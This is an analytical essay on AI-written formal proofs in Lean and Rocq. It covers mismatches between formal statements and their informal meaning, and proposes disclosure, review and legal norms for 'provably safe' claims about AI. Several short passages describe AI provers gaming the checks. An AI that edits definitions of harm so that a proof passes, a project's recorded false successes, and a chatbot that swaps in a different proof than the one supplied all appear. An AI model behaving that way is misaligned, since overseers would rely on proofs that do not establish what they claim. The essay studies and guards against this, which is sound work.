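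Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much people still have to read when Lean checks the proofs. They studied ten results that OpenAI had published in August, each with a complete Lean proof and a separate file for every main statement. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1, so someone who reads only the statements has far less to read. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, including some for notions that Lean's well-reviewed library already covers. OpenAI's records listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", so as far as the records show, no human expert had read them.

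One of the ten was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups. Within a day somebody published a critique, in which they argued that the groups in the counterexample lacked a required property. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other people found an apparent error in it. The institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models who was right. When Kallel and El Louadi collected their data on 28 August, they knew of no specialist who had read the 223-line statement and publicly explained what it meant.

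They contrast this with OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, which had no such Lean release. Five mathematicians published a readable version of that proof on the day of the announcement, and no such dispute arose. They argue that people who checked a proof by hand also checked its statement, since nobody can follow an argument without understanding what it is about. Automatic checking removes the reading, and with it this check of the statement. Two cases, which they acknowledge choosing because they were well documented, cannot establish this. Since the readable version appeared on the day of the announcement, OpenAI had presumably shown the five mathematicians the proof beforehand, and that may explain the difference as much as Lean does.

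They also argue that software can never check whether a formal statement matches an informal question, because it would need a formal version of the question, which somebody would then have to check. This argument applies Fetzer's point about programs and machines to meaning, and it is right about the final comparison between the formal and informal versions. Before that step, software can still prove that a home-made definition agrees with the library's, or that it gives the expected answer in familiar cases. Asking Lean to prove IsPrime(2) would have immediately exposed the flaw in Guu's toy definition.

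### The Navier–Stokes proof in two languages

In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. It published a long paper explaining the argument and a Lean proof that a checker accepts. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that their arguments differ in places.

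In one lemma, the paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker, though strong enough for the final result. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code bound the effect of pressure by different methods and get different bounds, which are hard to compare.

In their simplest example of this, they gave OpenAI's chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was valid but was not the argument the user had supplied.

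Bastounis and colleagues reasonably say that the Lean code does not show whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, so the paper needs ordinary refereeing. They do not claim that the proof contains an error. OpenAI described its code as a formalisation of "the results presented in" its papers. That description is accurate for the main theorem, but a reader could easily think it also covers the lemmas. A mathematician reusing the four-derivative estimate cannot cite the Lean code as verification of it.

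The paper's more ambitious claim is that faithful translation is, in general, strictly harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no computer can solve. Results of this type concern the hardest possible texts and don't rule out faithful translation of particular ones, just as people verify particular programs even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct.

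### DeMillo and Lipton return

DeMillo and Lipton think the October release confirms what they wrote with Alan Perlis in 1979. They argue that producing a proof now takes almost no effort, while mathematicians' attention is as limited as ever. So they say a company that publishes 722 unread papers is polluting mathematics and asking other people to clean up. They accept that a Lean proof may be free of logical errors, but say it transmits only one bit, verified or not verified, and gives no understanding.

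They make three main objections:

- **The definitions may be wrong.** Euler proved that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. A cube with a cube-shaped hole inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Mathematicians needed a century of counterexamples to work out which solids Euler's theorem was about. An AI may prove a flawless theorem about the wrong thing.
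- **The checker may be wrong.** Users have to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. If one false result enters a shared library, everything built on that library becomes doubtful.
- **The proof may be useless.** If a student cannot learn a new technique from it, then knowing that it exists contributes nothing to mathematics.

They end by challenging any company that thinks its AI has solved an important problem to submit an abstract to an American Mathematical Society meeting and send somebody who can explain the result, defend the definitions and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for its meetings.

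The objection about definitions is the strongest, and the Lech paper and the Connes dispute both support it. Euler's formula is a less helpful example than it seems, because Euler could not have begun a proof in Lean without defining a solid, and under a loose definition the proof would have failed on the hollow cube. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems this refinement will never end and provers will always report failure, but the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs had already shown otherwise.

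They overstate the objection about checkers. They say users must trust the AI's hidden reasoning, but the kernel checks the proof regardless of who wrote it. They cite OpenAI's withdrawn papers as evidence that the automated process is fragile, but the three retracted papers that Buzzard describes had not been run through a proof checker. They attribute nanoda's failure in July to "shared architectural blind spots", but the de Moura postmortem traces it to an unrelated bug in an outdated version. Their explanation does fit lean4lean, which inherited its bug. They also attribute Hales's blog post on Lean's reliability to Tao.

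A false result in a shared library would be serious, but once people have fixed the checker, they can run it on the old proofs again. This takes minutes for Lean's main library, whereas nobody could reread a century of journals after finding a mistake in one of them.

How useful these proofs are depends largely on what the reader wants. Hales writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who applies a theorem may feel the same way, while a graduate student will probably side with DeMillo and Lipton. Friedman, somewhere in between, believes results that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not convinced himself that they are true, though anyone with a large enough computer can question that authority.

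Their challenge is more useful than their tone suggests. NASA's review of SIFT exposed faults in much the same way, because someone had to explain the work aloud to people who were not already convinced.

### What this means for safety proofs

A proof about a power grid's controller or a gatekeeper for an AI system will probably resemble the Moonshine theorem more than Fermat's. Its statement will be short, but the statement's meaning will depend on thousands of lines that define the machine, its surroundings and harm. A library might define "harmful command" as any command on a certain list and then prove that the controller never issues one. Readers will take "harmful" in its everyday sense, as buyers did with "secure" in the Bell–LaPadula theorem. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that what people want, what they say they want, what somebody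 else writes in Lean and what they should have wanted can all differ.

Such a mistake usually does little harm in mathematics. The theorem about the wrong object is still true, and somebody who tries to use it will probably notice the mismatch. A safety specification may have no users except the system that relies on it, so the first sign of a mismatch may be an accident. Kallel and El Louadi make a similar point about one of the August results, a proof that a lattice problem related to new encryption schemes is hard. The proof uses its own definition of "hard", and they advise having somebody qualified review the specification before anyone relies on such a claim.

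The translation problem also matters more here because an official who approves a system will read the written safety argument, not the Lean code. If an AI produced both, the official may be approving an argument that no checker has examined, about a theorem that is true for other reasons. Updates add to the difficulty because, as Guu notes, a library can keep compiling after somebody changes a definition. A successful build therefore does not show that the theorem still means what it did when the reviewers read it.

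Buzzard's reassurance about the classification of finite simple groups does not carry over to safety. A wrong definition would probably have made the classification theorem impossible to prove, whereas a theorem that a system never causes harm becomes easier to prove each time the definition of harm leaves something out. If the AI that writes the proof is also allowed to edit the definitions, and its training rewards it whenever the checker accepts, it has an incentive to leave things out and needs no bug in Lean to do so. Comparator can prevent this if people write the challenge themselves and finalize it before the AI starts.

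## Norms of disclosure and review for provable-safety claims about AI

Even when an AI cannot change a theorem's statement, anyone who relies on the proof needs to know what the statement means, which system it describes and what else must be true. In several earlier disputes, someone already had this information, as SRI did about SIFT and Cohn did about VIPER. Norms for AI can therefore start by requiring developers to disclose what they know, which takes much less work than producing another proof.

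### What a developer should disclose

A developer who announces a proof should publish:

- the property, in plain words and in the formal text that the checker read (System Z met every formal rule for "secure" and gave any file to anyone who asked);
- the exact program, chip or network, with its version and a digital fingerprint (SRI had verified a different program from the one it delivered);
- the model of the machine and its surroundings (the model behind the Wi-Fi proof left out key installation, and twelve years passed before anyone exploited the gap);
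- every assumption, including any that the developer knows to be false (seL4's list does this for leakage channels);
- the trusted computing base (Cryspen's included a false description of some processor instructions);
- what nobody has proved (VIPER's sellers did not mention the missing links between the instruction set and the gates);
- the proof checkers, with their versions (the Collatz "disproof" got past nanoda because the copy was a week old).

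For a neural network, the second item has to include the hardware and number format, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

Some developers already come close to this. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* for a cryptographic program lists what its theorem does not cover, including timing, cache behaviour, power leakage and hardware faults. With its corecrypto library, Apple published its code for two quantum-resistant algorithms, the proofs about that code and the verification tools, so that outside experts can evaluate them.

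The security firm Zellic has published an unusually candid list of a proof's assumptions and limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete run of a small Linux program. The proof assumes that the processor is the same model as the development machine's, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Leip also points out that the theorem allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins. A summary would probably have left out that detail, which a customer might well want to know.

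### Who should look again

The people who review a specification should not have produced the proof or work for those who did. The sceptics who found inconsistent definitions in SIFT had no stake in the project, whereas the people who checked the 737 MAX worked for Boeing. When an AI writes the proofs, software can partly enforce this separation. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system in which people write the contracts, which state what each function must do, and an AI agent may write only the proofs. Automatic checks reject any change that weakens a contract or adds to the parts trusted without proof. The project needed these checks because it had recorded some false successes, but they stop only the kinds of cheating that someone anticipated.

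A second AI agent can do some of the reviewing. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, and counted a function only after a different agent approved the translation. So far 4,071 functions have passed. This is better than letting an agent approve its own work, but two copies of one model may misread a function in the same way, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes.

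Andrews and Zhang also tested every Lean copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. These tests check whether the copy behaves like the Python, which a proof about the copy cannot do. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) makes a similar case for testing beyond the proof, describing AI-written security software that has to pass a proof, tests with known answers, timing measurements and exchanges with other people's programs. A developer who has misunderstood a protocol may write the mistake into the specification and prove that the program meets it, but the program will then fail to communicate with OpenSSH. For an AI system, outsiders should also try to attack the whole product, as the HACMS red team did.

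Developers should keep a public record of "proved" properties that turn out to be false, because Littlewood and Strigini could find no figures on how often this happens. Such a record could become informative quickly. If outsiders checked 239 proved properties and found none false, they could be 95% confident that the underlying error rate was below about 1.3%, since (1 − 0.0125)²³⁹ is roughly 0.05. But this assumes that errors are independent. If all 239 proofs use the same model of a processor, one wrong rule in the model may undermine many of them, so developers should also record which shared part each error was in.

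When an assumption turns out to be false, the developer should correct or withdraw the claim and tell the people who rely on it. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme the day after Anthropic published its attack, and Lean's creator published an account of the July bug within about a week. After criticism of Cryspen's security advisories, Bhargavan wrote that the company was clarifying its policies on advisories and vulnerability reports for all its projects. A developer who has listed the assumptions by name can respond much faster, because customers can see at once which theorems used the failed assumption.

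### "X properties of Y"

Few people will read a full disclosure, so the wording of the headline matters. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants to abolish the notion of "formally verified software" and calls "formally verifying X properties of Y" the correct term. Under this rule, a headline would name the properties that were verified instead of calling the whole system verified.

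Keles argues that the shorthand used to be tolerable because researchers spent years on a proof and would have lost their reputations if they had verified something trivial. Other people also reviewed CompCert and seL4, built on them and found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by 10 and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps 1,000, which is far too much for peer review and the risk to researchers' reputations to keep in check.

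The rule is easy to follow and enforce, but a developer could obey it and still say nothing specific. "The safety of the controller is verified" names an X (safety) and a Y (the controller) without saying what safety means. In October 2025 the company Succinct Labs announced a joint project to "formally verify the correctness" of all the core "chips" (sets of equations, not hardware) of SP1 Hypercube, a program that produces short cryptographic proofs that other programs ran correctly. Gunton (2026) later had to explain, in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation, that the work established strong security properties for certain parts. "Correctness" was too broad an X, because a useful X is narrow enough that a reader could describe a system that lacks it.

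Keles's form also leaves out the assumptions and the model, where many of the failures in this history occurred. Keles asks for these separately, as a list of caveats with every claim. A headline can at least include the most important caveat, such as "on RISC-V processors".

### Questions for "checked in Lean"

In a post for the Xena Project, Buzzard suggests questions to ask about any theorem described as checked in Lean, especially if an AI wrote the code. They include whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles.

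Checking whether a formal statement matches the informal one can take an expert anywhere from a few seconds to many weeks. A proposed addition to a public collection needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, because Lean's carefully reviewed library does not yet contain them. For a safety claim, the informal statement is whatever the company told its customers, so a reviewer should compare the Lean text with both the press release and the technical paper.

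Somebody outside the company has to be able to run the code. Buzzard runs such code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because an AI-written file could in theory delete everything on the machine. A regulator would need the same precautions and might also have to borrow a machine, as Buzzard did for the Fermat proof.

A reader should also ask whether anyone has run an up-to-date independent checker and which axioms the code adds, since Lean accepts any statement an author declares to be an axiom.

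### The 239 entry points, line by line

In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced the largest set of program proofs so far, about 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing such software. Each library comes with fuzz harnesses, the small test programs that feed it inputs, and Anthropic turned their expected outcome into a theorem:

> For every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

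The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can only ever test a tiny fraction of them. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks. They total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles gives the total as a billion. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

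EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the conditions and what Anthropic is publishing. Set against the norms, the claim looks like this:

| Norm | What Anthropic and Theorem provide | How far it meets the norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property | A clear statement in plain words; formal text at least for the unchanged programs and for those it could not prove | Mostly |
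| Exact artefact | Compiled RISC-V programs, some of them after Claude had patched bugs | Partly |
| Model | One thread, static linking, modelled Linux behaviour, a fixed amount of memory | Yes |
| Assumptions | Input below 64 MB, and real machines that behave like the model | Mostly |
| Trusted computing base | Trusted components that were previously unpublished | Yes |
| What nobody proved | A section on limitations; no claim that the libraries have no other bugs | Yes |
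| Checkers | Rocq's kernel | Partly |
| Independent specification review | Test programs that predate the project | Partly |
| Testing outside the proof | Google's continuing fuzzing of the libraries | Yes |
| Error record and corrections | An invitation to outsiders to verify the work | A start |

The disclosure is weakest about which program was proved. The proofs on Anthropic's list are for programs that needed no changes. Where Claude fixed a bug first, the theorem is about the repaired program, which users do not have until the library's maintainers accept the repair and everyone updates. Reviewers should also read the repairs, because even a program that ignores its input and exits meets the specification, so a careless repair could satisfy the theorem by making the library stop early.

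Even an unrepaired program differs from the one on most people's computers. Leip quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", with a different version of the standard C library. The routine for comparing two pieces of text, for example, has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to verify. The proofs don't cover the ordinary version of a library, but they are still good evidence about it, because a mistake in the library's own C code will often show up on both kinds of machine.

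The proof checker, Rocq, also needs scrutiny, because Claude, which wrote these proofs, had already helped a researcher find contradictions in it. There is no sign that Claude used such a flaw here. Readers could be more confident that it didn't if the Rocq versions were listed and separate software checked the proofs again.

The project handled specifications better than most. Programmers had written the tests before anyone planned to prove anything, so Claude could not choose an easy target. But the project did its own translation into Rocq, and Theorem is not an outside reviewer. VentureBeat describes it as a start-up that sells AI-assisted verification, and its co-founder Jason Gross is one of the study's named contributors.

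Anthropic's one-line summary, that Claude "formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries", nearly follows Keles's rule, though it could name the property. The introduction is less precise. It presents formal verification as a possible way to guarantee that code is "free of bugs", but a library that never crashes on these tests may still give wrong answers. The next day, a trade site's headline omitted the property altogether. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) wrote that Claude produced the proofs "to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries".

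### Two claims about Signal

In a short talk published in November 2025, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying the messaging service Signal, "which will be the first ever formally verified messaging app". That sentence does not specify which property is to be proved, and it covers the entire app, including the screens, the contact list and the notifications. Tegmark used the future tense, but the written summary above the transcript describes his team as "creating" such an app, which a hurried reader could mistake for a completed result.

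"First ever" is also hard to assess without an X. *A Formal Analysis of Apple’s iMessage PQ3 Protocol*, by Linker, Sasse and Basin, had already presented what it called "the formal verification" of the protocol behind Apple's messages, though its proof concerns a model of the protocol, not Apple's code. Tegmark's project would therefore not be first if "formally verified" is read loosely, and nobody has verified a messaging app yet if the term is read strictly. Cryspen, which verified part of Signal's newer encryption code, had been more careful. It wrote in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that its proofs "only cover the core" of that code and that verifying everything was "still some distance away".

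Google DeepMind announced its own proof on 10 November 2026. Its wording becomes more exact the further one reads:

- The title of the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, has an object but no property.
- Their summary narrows this to "the core cryptographic protections in Signal down to machine instructions".
- The technical report by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, speaks of "key security properties" of libsignal, the library that implements the protocol, and names them. One is forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not reveal old messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after a break-in.

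The verified program is smaller still, a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages that does not include all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). In Keles's form, the claim might read: "Forward secrecy, authentication, post-compromise security and handshake secrecy of a one-to-one messaging program built from libsignal are verified for 64-bit ARM code, under published assumptions." This would fit in the first paragraph of a news story, though not in a headline.

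DeepMind discloses far more than Tegmark did. Its proofs are public, and its report has a section on the trusted computing base, which it puts at about 26,000 lines. *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) says that people reviewed every specification before the agents started on the proofs. DeepMind published its announcement and its report on the same day, but the announcement gives the proof's length as "over three million" lines and the report gives it as about 6.5 million. A checker reads every line either way, so the better figure to advertise is the 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

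Ganglani warns readers not to conclude that Signal has no bugs, and lists crashes and memory leaks among the things DeepMind did not check. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic and Theorem had done almost the reverse. They proved that certain programs do not crash, but did not check whether those programs keep secrets. A buyer who heard that both projects had "verified" their software would not know that the word meant different things, which is a good argument for Keles's rule.

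### Safety cases and the Nimrod warning

These disclosures belong in a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a regulator required one for an AI gatekeeper, the developer would have to explain why the model fits the world and what happens when an assumption fails, though a safety case can end up being neither read nor believed.

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and they treated preparing the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified,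 without telling its customer how many. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the result without reading BAE's reports.

A developer who has a machine-checked proof could easily slip into the same attitude. The proof would be the impressive part of the file, and the reviewer would be tempted to approve the assumptions without examining them. Haddon-Cave recommended short, plain documents written by the people who operate the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases". For AI, a regulator could ask the named reviewer to describe one way the proved system might still cause harm, which would be hard for someone who had not read the assumptions.

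### What present laws reach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most heavily trained AI models. All of them must publish a report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law does not require proofs, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This rule would cover a false claim that a model provably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but not a false claim about a messaging library. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

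New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These requirements apply to a proof only if the developer relies on it in its framework. A mistake found in a specification is not an incident, so neither state's incident rules would be likely to require a developer to report a broken proof before it had led to one.

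Illinois's SB 315 could matter more, since it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can ask for the formal statement, the list of assumptions and the version number, and can refuse a summary. But auditors need a standard to work from. DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, already calls for most of the items in the list above, so adapting it would be better than writing a standard from scratch.

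The European Union's AI Act regulates safety claims indirectly, through rules on what companies tell customers and officials. It mostly does not cover their public announcements. Providers of high-risk systems will have to tell customers what accuracy, robustness and security to expect, and describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. This is close to a duty to list assumptions, but the main high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027, and some not until August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and the European Commission can fine a developer for giving misleading answers to its questions.

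### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now have more access than any of these laws would give them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

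Evaluators in this position could confirm that the verified system is the one in use, which an outsider can't do. None of these organisations mainly reviews proofs, so they would probably need help with the formal text. Redactions are a more serious difficulty, because a company that removes an assumption from a report as confidential turns a conditional claim into an unconditional one. The agreements should therefore let evaluators state that a theorem has a further condition even when they cannot say what it is. California's law similarly makes developers who redact a required document describe what kind of information is missing and why.

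### Advertising law

The oldest tool, advertising regulation, may suit these claims best. Under a policy that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in the 1980s, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If they say "tests prove", they must have at least the level of evidence they advertise. By the same logic, a company that advertises a mathematical proof of safety must have one, a standard that the sellers of the VIPER microprocessor would have struggled to meet.

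The FTC has applied such rules to technical security claims. In 2020 it accused the video service Zoom of promising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have let the company read customers' meetings, and Zoom settled. American companies can also sue a competitor over false advertising, and competitors have the expertise to read a proof and a motive to do so. For example, Computational Logic, which had its own verified processor to promote, found much of what was missing in VIPER.

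Advertising law usually doesn't cover research papers, and whether it covers a company's research blog could depend on how closely the post is tied to a product. The hardest case is a claim that is literally true but omits its conditions. The FTC treats misleading omissions as deception, but someone would have to show that customers thought the claim covered more than the theorem does, and that this mattered to them. A published list of what has not been proved would make this much easier to show.

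### Secrecy

A full list of assumptions helps attackers choose targets, and developers may object to publishing one for that reason. But seL4's developers have published theirs for years. An attacker with a capable AI model can find many of the gaps anyway, while customers can't protect themselves without the list.

Unfixed bugs are different, and they may explain why Anthropic did not include proofs for the repaired programs in its list. Comparing a repaired program with the original can show an attacker where the bug is. Waiting until the bug is fixed is reasonable, but fixes can take a long time. By early November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities found by its models and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic publishes the details of each vulnerability when a fixed disclosure period ends, and withheld proofs could follow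 the same rule. The developer would publish a digital fingerprint of each proof on the day of the announcement and the proof itself by a set date, so that outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed it.

### Too few reviewers

Reviewers are also scarce in related work. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Anthropic's model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects by May 2026, and outside firms had checked 1,900 of them. About 91% of the flaws they checked were real. Jason Gross of Theorem told VentureBeat that he wouldn't know how to review 60,000 lines of code.

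A proof reduces the amount reviewers must read but doesn't eliminate it. A careful specialist reading 100 lines an hour would need 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks, to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proof, and more than 30 years to read the 6.5 million lines of proof. Some of the reading also doesn't have to be repeated for each program, because reviewers can examine a model of a processor once and then rely on it for hundreds of programs, as Leip points out.

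Reviewers can sample a large collection of specifications. If 24 of Anthropic's 239 specifications were faulty and a reviewer read 30 at random, the chance of missing all 24 would be about 3%. This works only if the reviewer samples from the complete collection, not just the part the developer chose to release.

### Costs that deter proof

Norms that demand too much could drive developers away, as the Orange Book's growing requirements did with vendors. A developer who faces twelve months of review for claiming that a system is "proved" safe may decide not to make the claim, and not to attempt the proof either.

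Proving has since become much cheaper. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification affordable for much more software, and the projects of 2026 support that prediction. Kleppmann also thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, but the Collatz "disproof" got past one seven months later. As proofs become cheaper, human review makes up a larger share of the total cost, so the objection has shifted from proof to review.

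The amount of review should depend on the consequences of failure. A developer who understands the proof can write down the seven disclosures in a few days at most, and everyone who uses the word "proved" in public can do that. Independent reviewers and outside attackers are worth paying for when a failure could hurt people. The developer of a small library can write that a property "is verified in Lean; nobody outside the project has reviewed the specification".

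### Threat modelling before proof

Many security engineers think the valuable work is threat modelling, which means listing who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. Hatfield-Dodds's preference for listing what could go wrong with an AI system is a version of this view. A lot of evidence supports the view. For example, a better list of threats would have helped more against KRACK and Spectre than a better proof.

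A company that can produce only a threat model or a machine-checked proof should usually choose the threat model. But a proof needs a threat model too, because someone has to decide which property to prove and what an attacker can do. To use a proof checker, the developer must then state those decisions exactly. Shoup could find the gap in OAEP's proof because such decisions had been stated exactly. For AI, the list of possible attackers must include the system itself, which may look for a way around the specification that its designers never considered. A reviewer with little time should examine the property and the assumptions, since the checker can verify the proof.
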